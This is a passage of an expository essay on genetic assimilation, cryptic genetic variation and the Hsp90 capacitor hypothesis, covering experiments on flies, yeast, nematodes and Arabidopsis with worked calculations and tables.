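The biologist August Weismann made a better-known attempt to pass on an acquired character in the nineteenth century. According to *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics*, he cut the tails off five successive generations of mice and found no effect on their descendants. The threshold model suggests why the two results differ. Amputation removes every mouse's tail, whatever its genes, so it does not help an experimenter pick out mice with a hereditary tendency to short tails. Heat, by contrast, affected only some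 flies, partly because of genetic differences between them.

Nanjundiah describes a stricter version of the procedure, which is not in the 1953 paper. In each generation, Waddington exposed only some members of a family to the stress, then bred from unexposed relatives of the flies that had responded best. The trait still became hereditary, although no ancestor of the final flies had experienced the stress. Cattle breeders rely on the same principle when they choose a bull because his sisters give a lot of milk.

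*Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics* argues that Waddington should count as a Lamarckian because a characteristic that first arose in response to the environment became hereditary. That fairly describes the population's history. But the article also holds that the necessary alleles were probably present from the beginning and that the experiment only brought them together, as selection does. The disagreement over whether Waddington was a Lamarckian is mostly about how to define the word.

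Some of Waddington's contemporaries had the opposite complaint, that the result was too ordinary to be interesting. One critic, Begg, pointed out that selection could obviously increase the capacity to respond to an abnormal environment. Waddington replied in *Selection of the Genetic Basis for an Acquired Character* that the essential point was that the character still developed in animals raised under normal conditions. The threshold model makes this unsurprising too, but Begg's argument did not include it.

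Broken crossveins have no known use to a fly, and Waddington chose them arbitrarily from several defects that heat produced. The ostrich story depends on a response that helps the animal. In *Rapid Evolution of Phenotypic Plasticity and Shifting Thresholds of Genetic Assimilation*, Sikkink, Reynolds and colleagues (2014) studied such a response in the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis remanei*. A sudden heat shock of 36.8 °C killed many young worms from the ancestral population, but far fewer if they had first been kept at a high but nonlethal temperature. Lines selected for survival of the shock soon withstood it without the earlier exposure. This looks like assimilation of a useful response, although selection for survival could also favour alleles that protect worms from heat in ways unrelated to that response.

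### Old variants or new mutations?

The alleles that Waddington selected could have been in the stock from the start or have arisen during the experiment. Waddington thought the first explanation was enough for the crossveinless lines. The response to selection began immediately, so at least some of the genetic differences were already there. Several genes were involved, so the second explanation would require several new mutations. These mutations would also have had too few generations to become common in such a large population, unless each one arose in many flies at once.

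Waddington's last argument is strong against mutations that arose late in the experiment but weaker against early ones, because a new mutation spreads more slowly when most flies already respond to heat. If 80 percent of heated flies have the defect and a new dominant mutation gives it to every carrier, carriers become parents only 1.25 times as often as the average fly. A mutation that starts as one copy in 4,000 then needs about 27 generations to reach a frequency of 10 percent. If only 40 percent of flies respond, the advantage is 2.5-fold and the mutation reaches that frequency in six or seven generations. The argument also does not apply to the final stage, when Waddington founded new lines from single pairs, because a rare mutation in one parent could become common in such a line at once.

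Waddington's failure to assimilate traits in inbred lines is more direct evidence. Heat and ether can damage an inbred fly's DNA as well as any other fly's, so if the treatment regularly supplied the necessary mutations, the inbred lines should have responded too. Their failure to respond suggests that it did not. This result doesn't rule out an occasional useful mutation, since a rare event may not happen in a handful of small lines. It also doesn't show that every allele in the successful lines was old. Waddington wrote that the X-linked condition in his bithorax stock might have arisen by mutation during the selection, or might have been present at a very low frequency from the start.

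Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues challenged the standard account in 2017. According to Genes to Genomes, the Genetics Society of America's blog, they took flies from natural populations and briefly heated the pupae in each generation until unusual forms emerged. They traced four of these forms to new mutations, some of them small deletions and others insertions of transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that can move to new places in the genome. They argued that the heat had caused these elements to move.

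The report shows that an experiment run on Waddington's plan can produce a hereditary trait that depends on a new mutation. An experimenter who looked only at the flies could easily mistake this for the assimilation of existing variants. The report does not show that Waddington's own lines arose this way, and the many genes involved in his crosses make it unlikely that one new mutation explains the crossveinless result. Finding a new mutation in a heated line also does not establish that heat caused it, which would require a count of new mutations in comparable unheated lines. Even if heat does cause such mutations, this would not support the inheritance of acquired characters, because nothing directs the mutations to the genes that would reproduce the parents' altered form.

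Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025), in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, made such a count for a different trait. They heated pupae and selected for extra wing veins in four inbred lines and in a mixed population made by crossing them. In the mixed population, the extra veins persisted without heat from the eighth generation onward. Two of the inbred lines died out after three generations of heating, a third never assimilated the trait, and the fourth, D907, assimilated it.

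D907 had almost four times as much genetic variation as the line that failed, so its response only appears to contradict Waddington's claim about inbred lines. Some of its chromosomes carried a long inverted segment, which hardly exchanges DNA with the normal version, so two different sets of alleles had survived side by side through the inbreeding. Most of the changes under selection were in that region. Inbred lines can therefore differ in how much variation they retain. Because the researchers ran the selection on D907 only once, the experiment provides little evidence of how reliably such a line would respond.

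Sabarís and colleagues found about as many new insertions of transposable elements in their heated lines as in the others. No new insertion had reached a frequency of 50 percent in the assimilated flies, and the few above 10 percent were not in or near genes whose activity had changed. Rare insertions might still have contributed a little. They also selected for extra veins in flies they had never heated, and this worked in both D907 and the mixed population. Some of the alleles must therefore have had visible effects under ordinary conditions from the start.

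These results do not refute those of 2017, which concerned other traits and stocks, but they show why the founders' DNA matters in such experiments. One variant that became more common in all the selected lines was itself a transposable element, inserted in the gene *Cad96Ca*. A researcher who examined only the final flies might have concluded that the heat had caused the insertion, but it was already present in the unselected populations.

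## Cryptic genetic variation and what its release proves

Most of the alleles that Waddington brought together in his crossveinless lines were probably already in his founding stock, where they had no visible effect at 25 °C. These alleles are examples of cryptic genetic variation, inherited differences that have little or no effect under usual conditions but a visible effect under others. The effects of many alleles depend on the environment or on other genes. An allele is cryptic when the conditions that bring out its effect have been rare or absent in the population's history. For example, an allele that has an effect only in frost is cryptic in a population of tropical flies, but not in one exposed to frost every winter.

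An allele that is cryptic for one trait can have a visible effect on another. Chandler and colleagues mention an allele in the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* that alters the vulva, the worm's egg-laying opening, only in the presence of certain other mutations. The allele also affects the worm's life history, so selection may have helped it spread in the laboratory even though its effect on the vulva was hidden.

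Geneticists can look for cryptic variation by finding individual alleles or by measuring how much the additive variance, V_A, rises when conditions change. The two approaches may give different impressions, because an allele carried by one fly in 10,000 may have a large effect when heat exposes it but add almost nothing to the population's variance.

### What can expose it

A new environment is the most familiar cause of the release of cryptic variation. Female yellow dung flies almost always have three organs for storing sperm, but in warmer conditions some develop four, and whether they do is partly inherited. The new environment need not be harmful. When experimenters fed shrimp to tadpoles of the toad *Scaphiopus couchii*, which is not normally carnivorous, additive genetic variance (V_A) increased for body size, gut length and stage of development.

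Disabling a gene can have the same result. Cystic fibrosis results from mutations in a single gene, but patients with the same mutation can differ in how badly it affects the lungs or intestines, partly because they carry different alleles of other genes. In *C. elegans*, six cells can form the vulva, and in normal worms of every wild strain three of them do. When experimenters disturbed this process with mutations, or by using a laser to kill the cell that signals the others to form the vulva, the strains differed markedly in how many cells responded and when. Even in undisturbed worms, the activity of one of the signalling pathways involved differed about twofold between strains, although these inherited differences did not show in the finished vulva.

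Crossing populations exposes alleles by combining them in new ways. In the earlier yeast example, allele A sped up growth only in cells that also carried B. If one population has A and b, and another has a and B, every cell in both grows at a rate of 10. Cells that grow at 12 appear only among the offspring of a cross.

Such effects can be large in mice. Researchers replaced single chromosomes of one strain with the corresponding chromosomes of another. For 20 of 90 traits of blood, bone and metabolism, at least one replacement changed the trait by more than the whole difference between the two strains. Interactions between genes could explain this, but so could chromosomes with opposite effects that cancel out in the intact strains.

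Inbreeding exposes recessive alleles. If such an allele has a frequency of 1 percent and animals mate at random, one animal in 10,000 has two copies. In the offspring of a brother and sister, the two copies of a gene have a one in four chance of descending from the same copy in a grandparent, so about one in 390 offspring has two copies of the allele. Masel (2013), in *Q&A*, counts recessive alleles as cryptic variants for this reason. She adds that inbreeding and crossing can expose variation in a single generation, but that hiding it again is slower and harder.

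### Why variance can rise without any loss of buffering

Biologists long treated the release of hidden variation as evidence of canalization, but it may be a misleading guide to mutational robustness. If the same alleles cause small differences in normal flies and large ones in mutants, normal development seems to reduce the effects of alleles, and the mutation seems to have damaged this ability. Mutational robustness, however, describes how little new mutations change a trait on average before selection acts on them, and selection has already filtered the standing variants that are released.

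Hermisson and Wagner (2004), in *The Population Genetic Theory of Hidden Variation and Genetic Robustness*, argued that a release of variation is to be expected whether or not the wild type is canalized. Their argument has five steps:

1. Under stabilizing selection, an allele that moves a trait far from the favoured value reduces survival or reproduction. Selection keeps such alleles rare.
2. Selection does not remove an allele that has no effect under present conditions, so drift can make it common.
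3. A major mutation or a new environment increases the effects of some alleles and reduces the effects of others.
4. Which effects increase does not depend on which alleles are common.
5. The alleles that lose large effects were therefore mostly rare and contributed little variance. Some of those that gain large effects are common and contribute a great deal.

The arithmetic is simple in a haploid population, where each individual has one copy of each gene. A variant with frequency *p* that adds *a* units to the trait contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)*a*². Suppose a variant of gene 1 adds two units under present conditions and nothing after conditions change, while a variant of gene 2 does the reverse. Selection has held the variant of gene 1 at 1 percent, and the variant of gene 2 has drifted to 50 percent.

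| | Frequency | Effect before | Variance before | Effect after | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene 1 | 1% | 2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Gene 2 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Both genes | | | 0.04 | | 1 |

The genetic variance rises about 25-fold. But if new mutations are equally likely to produce either variant, their average effect is one unit both before and after the change, so mutational robustness is unchanged.

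Suppose a second population has lived under the new conditions for so long that selection has made the variant of gene 2 rare, while the variant of gene 1 has drifted to 50 percent. Moving this population to the old conditions also raises its variance 25-fold. An experimenter who studied only one of the populations might conclude that development is well buffered in that population's usual conditions and poorly buffered in the other, and an experimenter who studied only the other population would conclude the opposite.

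Variance can rise even when the average effect of a new mutation on the trait falls. If the variant of gene 2 adds only one unit after the change, that average effect halves, from 1 to 0.5, but the variance rises to 0.25, about six times its original value.

The mean also rises in this example, and a higher mean can inflate the variance. If individuals with neither variant measure 10 units, the mean rises from 10.02 to 11. Scaling up every measurement by the proportion the mean rose would increase the variance only about 1.2-fold, so the higher mean explains little of the 25-fold increase.

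A frequency of 50 percent is a generous assumption, since most alleles without effects are also rare. But if all these alleles suddenly gained equal effects, the common ones would supply most of the variance. About four fifths would come from alleles with frequencies above 10 percent, if the number of alleles at frequency *p* is proportional to 1/*p*.

The argument also works when no allele is completely silent. Suppose mutation produces each variant in one individual per 100,000 per generation, and each variant reduces its carriers' offspring in proportion to the square of its effect. If a variant with an effect of two units reduces offspring by 0.1 percent, it settles at a frequency of 0.00001/0.001, or 1 percent. A variant with an effect of one unit reduces offspring by a quarter as much, so it settles at 4 percent. Together, two such variants contribute a variance of about 0.08. If a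 change of conditions swaps their effects, the variance doubles to about 0.16, even though selection was acting on both variants and the sizes of the mutational effects are the same as before.

### When the argument fails

Allele frequencies must reflect the alleles' effects under the old conditions, so Hermisson and Wagner assume that the population is near a balance between mutation, selection and drift. A new laboratory population made by crossing two strains does not meet this requirement, because every allele that differs between the strains starts at about 50 percent. If both variants in the table had that frequency, the variance would be 1 both before and after the change.

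A very small population may not meet the condition either. According to Masel, selection against an allele is effective only if the allele reduces fitness by more than about 1/N_e, where N_e is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals that contribute to the next generation. Selection therefore works against an allele that reduces fitness by 0.1 percent in a population much larger than 1,000 but not in one of 100, where even alleles with large effects may drift to high frequencies.

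The conditions that expose the variation must also have been rare. If a hot summer comes every few generations, selection removes alleles that do harm in heat, so the next hot summer will expose fewer of them. For the same reason, the released variance should shrink if the new conditions last.

The argument also depends on the effects of different alleles changing in different ways, so it does not apply if every effect grows by the same factor. Suppose a mutation doubles all effects, so that the variant of gene 1 now adds four units and the variant of gene 2 still adds none. The variance rises fourfold, and new mutations have twice the effect they would have had before. In that case, release is sound evidence that the normal state is more robust.

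Rendel's explanation of bristles has this property because all the genes in it act through one underlying scale. In *Evolution of Phenotypic Robustness*, Hermisson and Wagner accept that release would show canalization if this picture were right, but they think one scale is too simple. With two or more underlying quantities, a mutation can make a trait more sensitive to one and less sensitive to another. They report that the original experiments show such variable interactions in every case where researchers had suspected canalization.

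Other evidence supports this assumption. Waddington's bithorax stock did not fit a single scale either. *Dynamic genetic architecture of yeast response to environmental perturbation* reports that some yeast loci interacted with many others in some environments and with few or none in others. These changes hid genetic variation in some environments and released it in others.

Hermisson and Wagner say that the bias could easily account for all the observed releases if interactions vary strongly enough. This makes canalization unnecessary as an explanation but does not rule it out. Bristle number may still be less sensitive to new mutations at four bristles than at two, and the release of standing variation alone cannot show whether it is.

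A fairer comparison would use lines that selection has not pushed toward the same trait value. Hermisson and Wagner describe such an experiment, published by Gibson and van Helden in 1997, on the size and shape of halteres in fly lines from different populations. The lines' normal halteres differed because of drift or because selection had favoured different values. Introducing a mutation in *Ultrabithorax* did not increase the variation among the lines. Other experimenters had found large increases when they introduced mutations affecting bristles or the eye's light-sensing cells into lines that shared an optimum. Hermisson and Wagner's argument predicts this contrast, but the evidence is modest because the traits differed as well as the lines' histories.

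Release shows that normal conditions hide the effects of the alleles that became visible. To test whether normal conditions also reduce the effects of mutations in general, researchers need to collect new mutations before selection can sort them, then measure the same mutations under normal and disrupted conditions. Elena and Lenski made a similar comparison between ancestral and evolved bacteria in 2001 and found no evidence that the evolved bacteria had become more robust to mutations. In 2013, *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness* reported that no one had yet shown that any specific gene product makes organisms more robust to naturally occurring mutations than they would be without it. Schell and colleagues discuss a more recent test of this kind on Hsp90 in yeast.

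The argument also concerns only genetic variance, so it does not explain why the *canalized-1* tomatoes varied.

### A hidden trait in yeast colonies

Most studies detect cryptic variation without identifying the alleles or explaining what hid them. In *Transcriptional Derepression Uncovers Cryptic Higher-Order Genetic Interactions*, Taylor and Ehrenreich (2015) traced one hidden trait to its genes. They crossed a laboratory strain of baker's yeast with a strain derived from a clinical sample. Both strains form smooth colonies, but a spontaneous mutation in the gene *IRA2* arose while they were making the cross, and some offspring that carried it formed rough colonies.

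*IRA2* normally restrains the Ras pathway, a chain of signals that controls many other genes. The mutant gene makes a shortened protein that still partly works. Colonies of both parent strains stay smooth even with the mutation, so the mutation alone is not enough to make a colony rough.

To find the other alleles, the researchers mated a rough strain back to each parent and collected rough offspring. They pooled the cells from each mating and sequenced their DNA. Alleles that make no difference to the trait come from either parent in such a pool, whereas nearly all the cells share any allele that roughness requires. The researchers then swapped individual alleles in living yeast to confirm which genes were responsible. They found that an *IRA2* mutant is rough if it has either of two combinations:

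| Gene | First combination | Second combination |
|---|---|---|
| *END3* | Laboratory | Clinical |
| *FLO8* | Clinical | Clinical |
| *MSS11* | Laboratory | Laboratory |
| *TRR1* | Clinical | Either |
| *MGA1* | Either | Laboratory |
| *SFL1* | Either | Laboratory |

The laboratory strain lacks the required version of *FLO8*, and the clinical strain lacks the required version of *MSS11*, so neither parent has a complete set. If the genes are inherited independently, one in 16 of the offspring with the *IRA2* mutation should have the first combination and one in 32 the second.

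Taylor and Ehrenreich examined 42 rough offspring from a new cross, and all had one of the two combinations. They concluded that they had found the complete genetic basis of the trait under their conditions, although a sample of 42 could easily miss a combination responsible for 1 or 2 percent of rough colonies. Forty colonies had the first combination and only two had the second, a ratio of 20 to 1 instead of the expected 2 to 1. The researchers suggest that the sample may have been too small, or that their method of isolating offspring favoured cells with an allele near the laboratory version of *END3*. Chance is a poor explanation, because if the true ratio were 2 to 1, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 100,000 such samples.

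The researchers next looked for what had hidden the alleles. Four of the six genes make proteins that turn other genes on or off, and a likely target was *FLO11*, which makes a surface protein that helps cells stick together. *FLO11* was inactive in both parents and active in rough colonies, and deleting it made rough colonies smooth. Putting the *IRA2* mutation into the clinical strain activated *FLO11*, but the colonies remained smooth because that strain lacks some of the other alleles needed for rough colonies. The mutation did not activate *FLO11* in the laboratory strain, probably because its *FLO8*, the main activator of *FLO11*, is broken.

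The protein made by *SFL1* normally represses *FLO11*, so Taylor and Ehrenreich tested whether deleting *SFL1* would also expose the trait. They found no rough colonies among thousands of offspring from a cross with normal copies of *IRA2* and *SFL1*. When they deleted *SFL1* from both parents and left *IRA2* intact, rough colonies appeared. Of the 44 they examined, 43 had the same four alleles as the first combination in the table.

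Geneticists call a gene a capacitor if impairing it exposes variants that are otherwise cryptic. Both *IRA2* and *SFL1* fit this description, and they hide largely the same variants. Neither needs to have evolved to hide them, because a protein that keeps *FLO11* switched off can, as a side effect, hide inherited differences in the proteins that would otherwise switch the gene on.

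## The Hsp90 experiments and their rival explanations

The genes that Taylor and Ehrenreich identified hide variation in a single trait, the texture of a yeast colony. Hsp90 has attracted much more attention because impairing it can alter almost any part of a fly's body. The best-known explanation is that a shortage of Hsp90 exposes the effects of existing genetic variants. Some of the changes could instead result from altered DNA packaging, new mutations or, in yeast, the gain or loss of whole chromosomes.

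### How Hsp90 works

Cells make more heat shock proteins when heat or another stress damages their contents. Hsp90, a heat shock protein named for its mass of about 90 kilodaltons, is plentiful even without stress. It makes up 1 to 2 percent of all the protein in a cell, according to Somogyvári, Khatatneh and Sőti (*Hsp90*, 2022).

Two copies of Hsp90 join at one end and form a clamp with two arms. Two other chaperones, Hsp70 and Hsp40, first bind to a new or misfolded protein and keep it from clumping. Hsp90 then also binds to the protein. ATP, a molecule that supplies energy, attaches to the arms, and the clamp closes. When the ATP splits, the clamp releases the protein and opens again. Helper proteins called co-chaperones bring particular kinds of protein to the clamp and speed up the splitting of ATP. The drug geldanamycin stops the cycle by occupying the place where ATP attaches.

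A client of Hsp90 is a protein that depends on it to become or stay functional. Somogyvári and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 percent of human kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, depend on Hsp90. Steroid hormone receptors are also clients, and Hsp90 helps them bind the hormone. Clients share no sequence that Hsp90 recognizes, but many are large and unstable. Sangster, Bahrami and colleagues describe them as metastable, meaning only just stable enough to keep their shape, in *Phenotypic Diversity and Altered Environmental Plasticity in Arabidopsis thaliana with Reduced Hsp90* (2007).

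Many of Hsp90's client proteins carry signals, including those that direct an embryo's growth, which helps explain why a shortage of Hsp90 can affect so many parts of the body. Hsp90 can be a potentiator as well as a capacitor, because some mutations need active Hsp90 to have their effect. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* describes one example, drug resistance in fungi.

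The amount of Hsp90 matters because each molecule has to attach to a client to help it. Let H be the concentration of free Hsp90, and K the concentration at which half the molecules of a given client have Hsp90 attached. In the simplest model of binding, the share of client molecules with Hsp90 attached is

H/(H + K)

A client with a low K binds tightly. The table compares two imaginary clients.

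| Free Hsp90 | Tightly binding client (K = 0.1) | Weakly binding client (K = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 9% |

Halving the free Hsp90 makes little difference to the tightly binding client, but the weaker-binding one loses a third of its share. Real cells are more complicated, but halving the dose can still have a large effect. *The Hsp90 Capacitor, Developmental Remodeling, and Evolution* (Rutherford, Hirate and Swalla, 2007) reports that losing one of the two copies of the Hsp90 gene seriously impairs many clients in flies and other species, although the animals usually survive and can reproduce.

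Stress could have a similar effect, because heat makes many other proteins unfold, and Hsp90 binds to these too, leaving less for its usual clients. Cells partly make up for this by producing more chaperones, including Hsp90. In an unstressed cell, Hsp70 and Hsp90 keep a protein named HSF1 inactive. When damaged proteins draw these chaperones away, HSF1 enters the nucleus and turns on the chaperone genes.

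A stressed cell therefore runs short of free Hsp90 only if protein damage increases demand for it faster than the cell makes more. Rutherford and colleagues argue that this can happen even when the amount of Hsp90 rises a few-fold. *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, a 2025 study of flour beetles, also treats a shortage under stress as possible. But *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change* (Carey, Gorman and Rutherford, 2006) presents a shortage under severe stress as something biologists believe, not as a measured fact. Mild stress might leave a cell with more free Hsp90 than before.

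### The capacitor hypothesis

In electronics, a capacitor stores charge and can release it later. The hypothesis that Hsp90 does something similar with genetic variation combines three claims:

1. **Storage.** When Hsp90 is plentiful, many inherited differences have no visible effect. Selection cannot remove them, so they accumulate.
2. **Release.** Stress leaves too little Hsp90, and the hidden differences begin to affect the phenotype.
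3. **Independence.** If a new form is useful, selection brings together the alleles that favour it, until it appears even with a normal supply of Hsp90.

Selection can make a trait that first appeared during a shortage of Hsp90 persist once Hsp90 returns to normal. This is genetic assimilation, with the shortage in place of the heat Waddington used. Even if Hsp90 hides genetic variants, ordinary stress might never expose them, and even if stress does expose them, natural selection might reject them all.

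A mutation that disables a capacitor gene arises in one individual, but Carey and colleagues point out that severe stress could reduce free Hsp90 in every member of a population at once. Selection could then act on many combinations of alleles in the same generation.

Hsp90 can mask the effects of a variant in a protein that is not its client. Suppose an eye develops normally if a signal's strength is at least 50. The usual strength is 100, and a variant of one protein in the signalling chain lowers it to 70, which is still enough. If a shortage of Hsp90 impairs a client elsewhere in the chain and weakens the signal by 35 percent, it falls to 65 in ordinary flies and 45.5 in flies with the variant. Only the flies with the variant then develop abnormal eyes, although the client has the same sequence in all the flies. Rutherford and colleagues call this indirect buffering and think it is common.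 In direct buffering, Hsp90 helps an unstable version of a client to fold.

### Flies with half the usual Hsp90

*Organismal Roles of Hsp90* traces the discovery to a search for mutations that lessened known defects in signalling. Some of these mutations were in *Hsp83*, the fly's gene for Hsp90, and the mutants' offspring had deformities in different parts of the body, depending on their other genes.

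Such mutations kill flies that inherit two copies, so Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist studied flies with one normal and one mutant copy. UChicago Medicine's *First molecular mechanism for promoting evolutionary change* (1998) describes how Rutherford crossed flies with half the usual amount of functional Hsp90 to flies from several populations. A few of the offspring had thickened wing veins, strangely arranged bristles, or deformed eyes or legs. Flies without the mutation developed the same kinds of defect when the researchers gave them a drug that inhibits Hsp90.

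Treatment with the drug geldanamycin is an important check because a chromosome with an *Hsp83* mutation also carries alleles of many other genes, which might have caused the deformities. Geldanamycin could have side effects of its own, but they are unlikely to match the effects of those alleles. The simplest explanation of the similar results is that the mutation and the drug both impair Hsp90.

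The kind of defect depended on the population. Crosses with one population produced odd-shaped wings, while some offspring of another had bristles and leg-like structures in place of antennae. If a shortage of Hsp90 simply damaged the most delicate organ, the same defects should have appeared in every population. Rutherford and colleagues add that repeatedly reducing Hsp90 in a given strain produced that strain's characteristic defects. This suggests that the alleles responsible were already common in normal-looking flies.

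Rutherford and Lindquist then bred affected flies with each other, and the defects became more common. After several rounds, as many as 90 percent of the flies had them. Hsp90 levels had returned to normal by then, but the defects persisted. Lindquist took the gradual increase to mean that selection had to bring several variants together to produce a particular defect.

Carey and colleagues followed one of these traits, a deformed eye. All their lines descended from a single deformed male and three or four normal-looking females. The experimenters selected for the deformity in the "high" lines and against it in the "low" lines. After 42 generations, and some further inbreeding of the high lines, 28 to 52 percent of flies in the three high lines had deformed eyes at 25 °C, compared with about 1 percent or fewer in the three low lines.

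The *Hsp83* mutation had disappeared from the lines, almost certainly because its carriers left fewer offspring. Crossing it back into the high lines increased the share of flies with deformed eyes. The deformity no longer required the mutation, but the amount of Hsp90 still affected how often the deformity appeared.

The threshold model used earlier for crossveinless wings explains both observations if a shortage of Hsp90 takes the place of heat. If liability has the same variance in every line, the difference between 0.4 percent in the lowest line and 52 percent in the highest corresponds to about 2.7 standard deviations of liability. This shift need not come from a single allele.

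Inbreeding also exposes recessive alleles and may have contributed to these results, especially as the experimenters inbred the high lines further. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because the low lines descended from the same few flies and the deformity remained rare in them. It also cannot explain the defects that first appeared in crosses between different stocks.

Carey and colleagues crossed the high lines with an unrelated inbred strain and mapped 17 loci that affected the deformity. This is strong evidence that many genes influence it, but some of these loci may have played no part in the original selection and may only differ between the high lines and the other strain.

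### A comparison of matched flies

In the earlier crosses, mutant and normal flies could differ at many genes besides *Hsp83*. Milton, Ulane and Rutherford (2006) removed most of these differences in *Control of Canalization and Evolvability by Hsp90*. They crossed an *Hsp83* mutation into a highly inbred strain for more than 38 generations, then mated the resulting females to males from nine inbred lines descended from a wild population. Each cross produced brothers that were nearly identical except that some carried the mutation and others carried a normal copy of the gene.

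The researchers measured 450 males of each kind, 50 from each cross. The table gives standard deviations for five traits, in number of bristles or, for the wing, in the researchers' units of area.

| Trait | Normal copy | Mutant copy |
|---|---|---|
| Bristles on the scutellum | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Large bristles on the thorax | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Small bristles on top of the head | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Bristles on the side of the thorax | 1.73 | 1.71 |
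| Wing area | 93.6 | 96.0 |

Only the first two increases in the table are statistically convincing, and they occurred in the traits that normally vary least. Eight normal flies and 35 mutants had an unusual number of scutellar bristles. The average number of bristles barely changed, from 3.99 to 3.97, so a shift in the average cannot explain the wider spread.

This experiment meets several of Dworkin's requirements for a fair comparison, although nine lines is a small sample of genotypes. The mutation's effect on these two bristle counts differed between lines, as expected if Hsp90 interacts with alleles that the lines do not share.

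But some of the additional variation was not genetic. The 50 mutant males from a single cross were almost identical genetically, yet their scutellar and thoracic bristles varied more than those of their normal brothers. The differences between a fly's left and right sides also increased. A shortage of Hsp90 therefore makes development more sensitive to chance events as well as to genetic differences.

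### Seedlings and wild flies

Christine Queitsch, Todd Sangster and Lindquist extended the work in 2002 to *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed that plant geneticists use as a model organism. According to Rutherford and colleagues, nonlethal doses of Hsp90 inhibitors caused a surprising variety of abnormalities in developing seedlings. Carey and colleagues report that almost any feature of the seedlings could change, depending on their genetic background.

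Some of the seedlings came from recombinant inbred lines, which are made by crossing two strains and inbreeding the descendants. Treated seedlings from the same line differed from each other even though they were nearly identical genetically. Sangster, Salathia and colleagues (2008), in *HSP90-buffered genetic variation is common in Arabidopsis thaliana*, note that the altered phenotypes have low penetrance, meaning that only a small share of plants with a given genotype show them.

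Hidden genetic differences can exist even when penetrance is low, but low penetrance affects how researchers can detect them. Suppose 20 percent of the treated seedlings in one line have curled leaves, compared with 2 percent in another. The difference between the lines is genetic, but chance may determine which seedlings within a line are affected. If so, breeding from the affected plants of the first line would not increase the share of affected seedlings in the next generation, but breeding from the affected plants in a mixed population would, because most of them would come from the first line.

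Experiments with laboratory mutations and drugs also don't show whether low levels of Hsp90 ever occur in nature. *Hsp90 depletion goes wild* (Siegal and Masel, 2012) discusses two natural variants of the fly Hsp90 gene that reduce its activity. Sgrò, Wegener and Hoffmann described one of them in 2010. It lies in the protein-coding part of the gene and probably makes Hsp90 less active, though nobody knew by how much. It increased variation in normally invariant bristle traits but not in naturally variable ones, much like the laboratory mutation in Milton and colleagues' experiment.

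Chen and Wagner (2012), in *Hsp90 is important for fecundity, longevity, and buffering of cryptic deleterious variation*, studied natural *Hsp83* mutations in more than 4,500 flies. One mutation, a transposable element inserted in the promoter (the stretch of DNA that controls how active a gene is), halved Hsp90 production. Under inbreeding, survival and reproduction declined faster in flies with this mutation than in flies with the common version of the gene, and the difference was larger at higher temperatures.

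We would expect this if normal levels of Hsp90 reduce the harm that recessive alleles do. It is less direct evidence than a mapped allele, because flies already short of Hsp90 might cope badly with any additional burden. The two natural variants show that wild flies can tolerate reduced Hsp90 activity, and they support the storage claim. They provide little evidence about release under stress, because these flies inherit their low activity and have it in good conditions as well as bad.

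### Altered chromatin in a nearly uniform strain

In a cell's nucleus, DNA winds around proteins called histones, and together they form chromatin. Chemical tags on the histones affect how active nearby genes are, and some patterns of activity can pass to later generations without a change in the DNA sequence. Biologists now call this epigenetic inheritance, a narrower use of "epigenetic" than Waddington's. If impairing Hsp90 alters chromatin in a heritable way, a population might respond to selection without hidden alleles.

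Sollars, Lu and colleagues (2002), in *Evidence for an Epigenetic Mechanism by which Hsp90 Acts as a Capacitor*, tested the effect of Hsp90 in a fly strain with very little genetic variation. The strain carried a mutation that makes the eyes small, rough and sensitive to further disturbance. When the mother had a mutant copy of *Hsp83*, the gene for Hsp90, 6 to 15 percent of the offspring had outgrowths on their eyes, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent in the strain itself. Mutations in several genes for chromatin proteins had the same effect when the mother carried them.

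The researchers then fed geldanamycin to flies of this strain, chose offspring with outgrowths, and bred from affected flies for 13 generations without the drug. The proportion with outgrowths rose until the sixth generation and then stayed steady. In a later test cross, about 65 percent of the offspring were affected. Sollars and colleagues concluded that the response probably did not require genetic variation.

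The researchers tested whether chromatin was involved by adding drugs that prevent cells from removing certain histone tags to the food of flies from the selected line. One drug reduced the share of affected offspring from about 65 to 25 percent, and another reduced it to about 35 percent. This shows that chromatin influences whether the outgrowths appear, but the flies could still have inherited an ordinary allele rather than altered chromatin, because a drug that changes the activity of many genes could also suppress an allele's effect. The effective doses were also close to harmful ones, since doubling the dose of either drug killed more than 90 percent of the offspring.

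It is also uncertain whether the strain lacked genetic variation. Sollars and colleagues relied on an estimate for a similar strain, of at most one single-letter difference per 21,000 letters of DNA. The fly's genome has about 120 million letters, excluding its most repetitive parts, so this limit allows some 5,700 differences. In the experiment of Sabarís and colleagues, the inbred line D907 assimilated extra wing veins, which shows that an inbred line can hold enough variation to respond to selection.

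Selection against the outgrowths provides better evidence. Their frequency returned to its original level after two or three generations, although Sollars and colleagues mention this result without giving the numbers. Ordinary selection on many genes would be slower. If 65 percent of flies are affected and the heritability of liability is 0.5, the threshold model predicts that 23 percent would still be affected after three generations of breeding only from normal flies. Even with a heritability of 1, about 9 percent would be. A single dominant allele of strong effect could disappear faster, so the result does not exclude every genetic explanation.

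Altered chromatin is therefore a plausible explanation for this defect in this strain. It is less convincing as a general explanation, because the strain already had a mutation affecting its eyes, and differences in chromatin alone do not easily explain why each fly population has its own characteristic defects. Sollars and colleagues themselves proposed that a shortage of Hsp90 acts through both chromatin and existing genetic variation.

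### New insertions and changed chromosomes

The second alternative explanation is that reducing Hsp90 activity causes new mutations. Cells in the germline, which produces eggs and sperm, use short RNA molecules and proteins such as Piwi to keep transposable elements from moving. Siegal and Masel report that Specchia, Piacentini and colleagues found in 2010 that reducing Hsp90 activity interferes with this defence. They traced one deformity like those Rutherford and Lindquist had seen to a new insertion rather than an existing allele.

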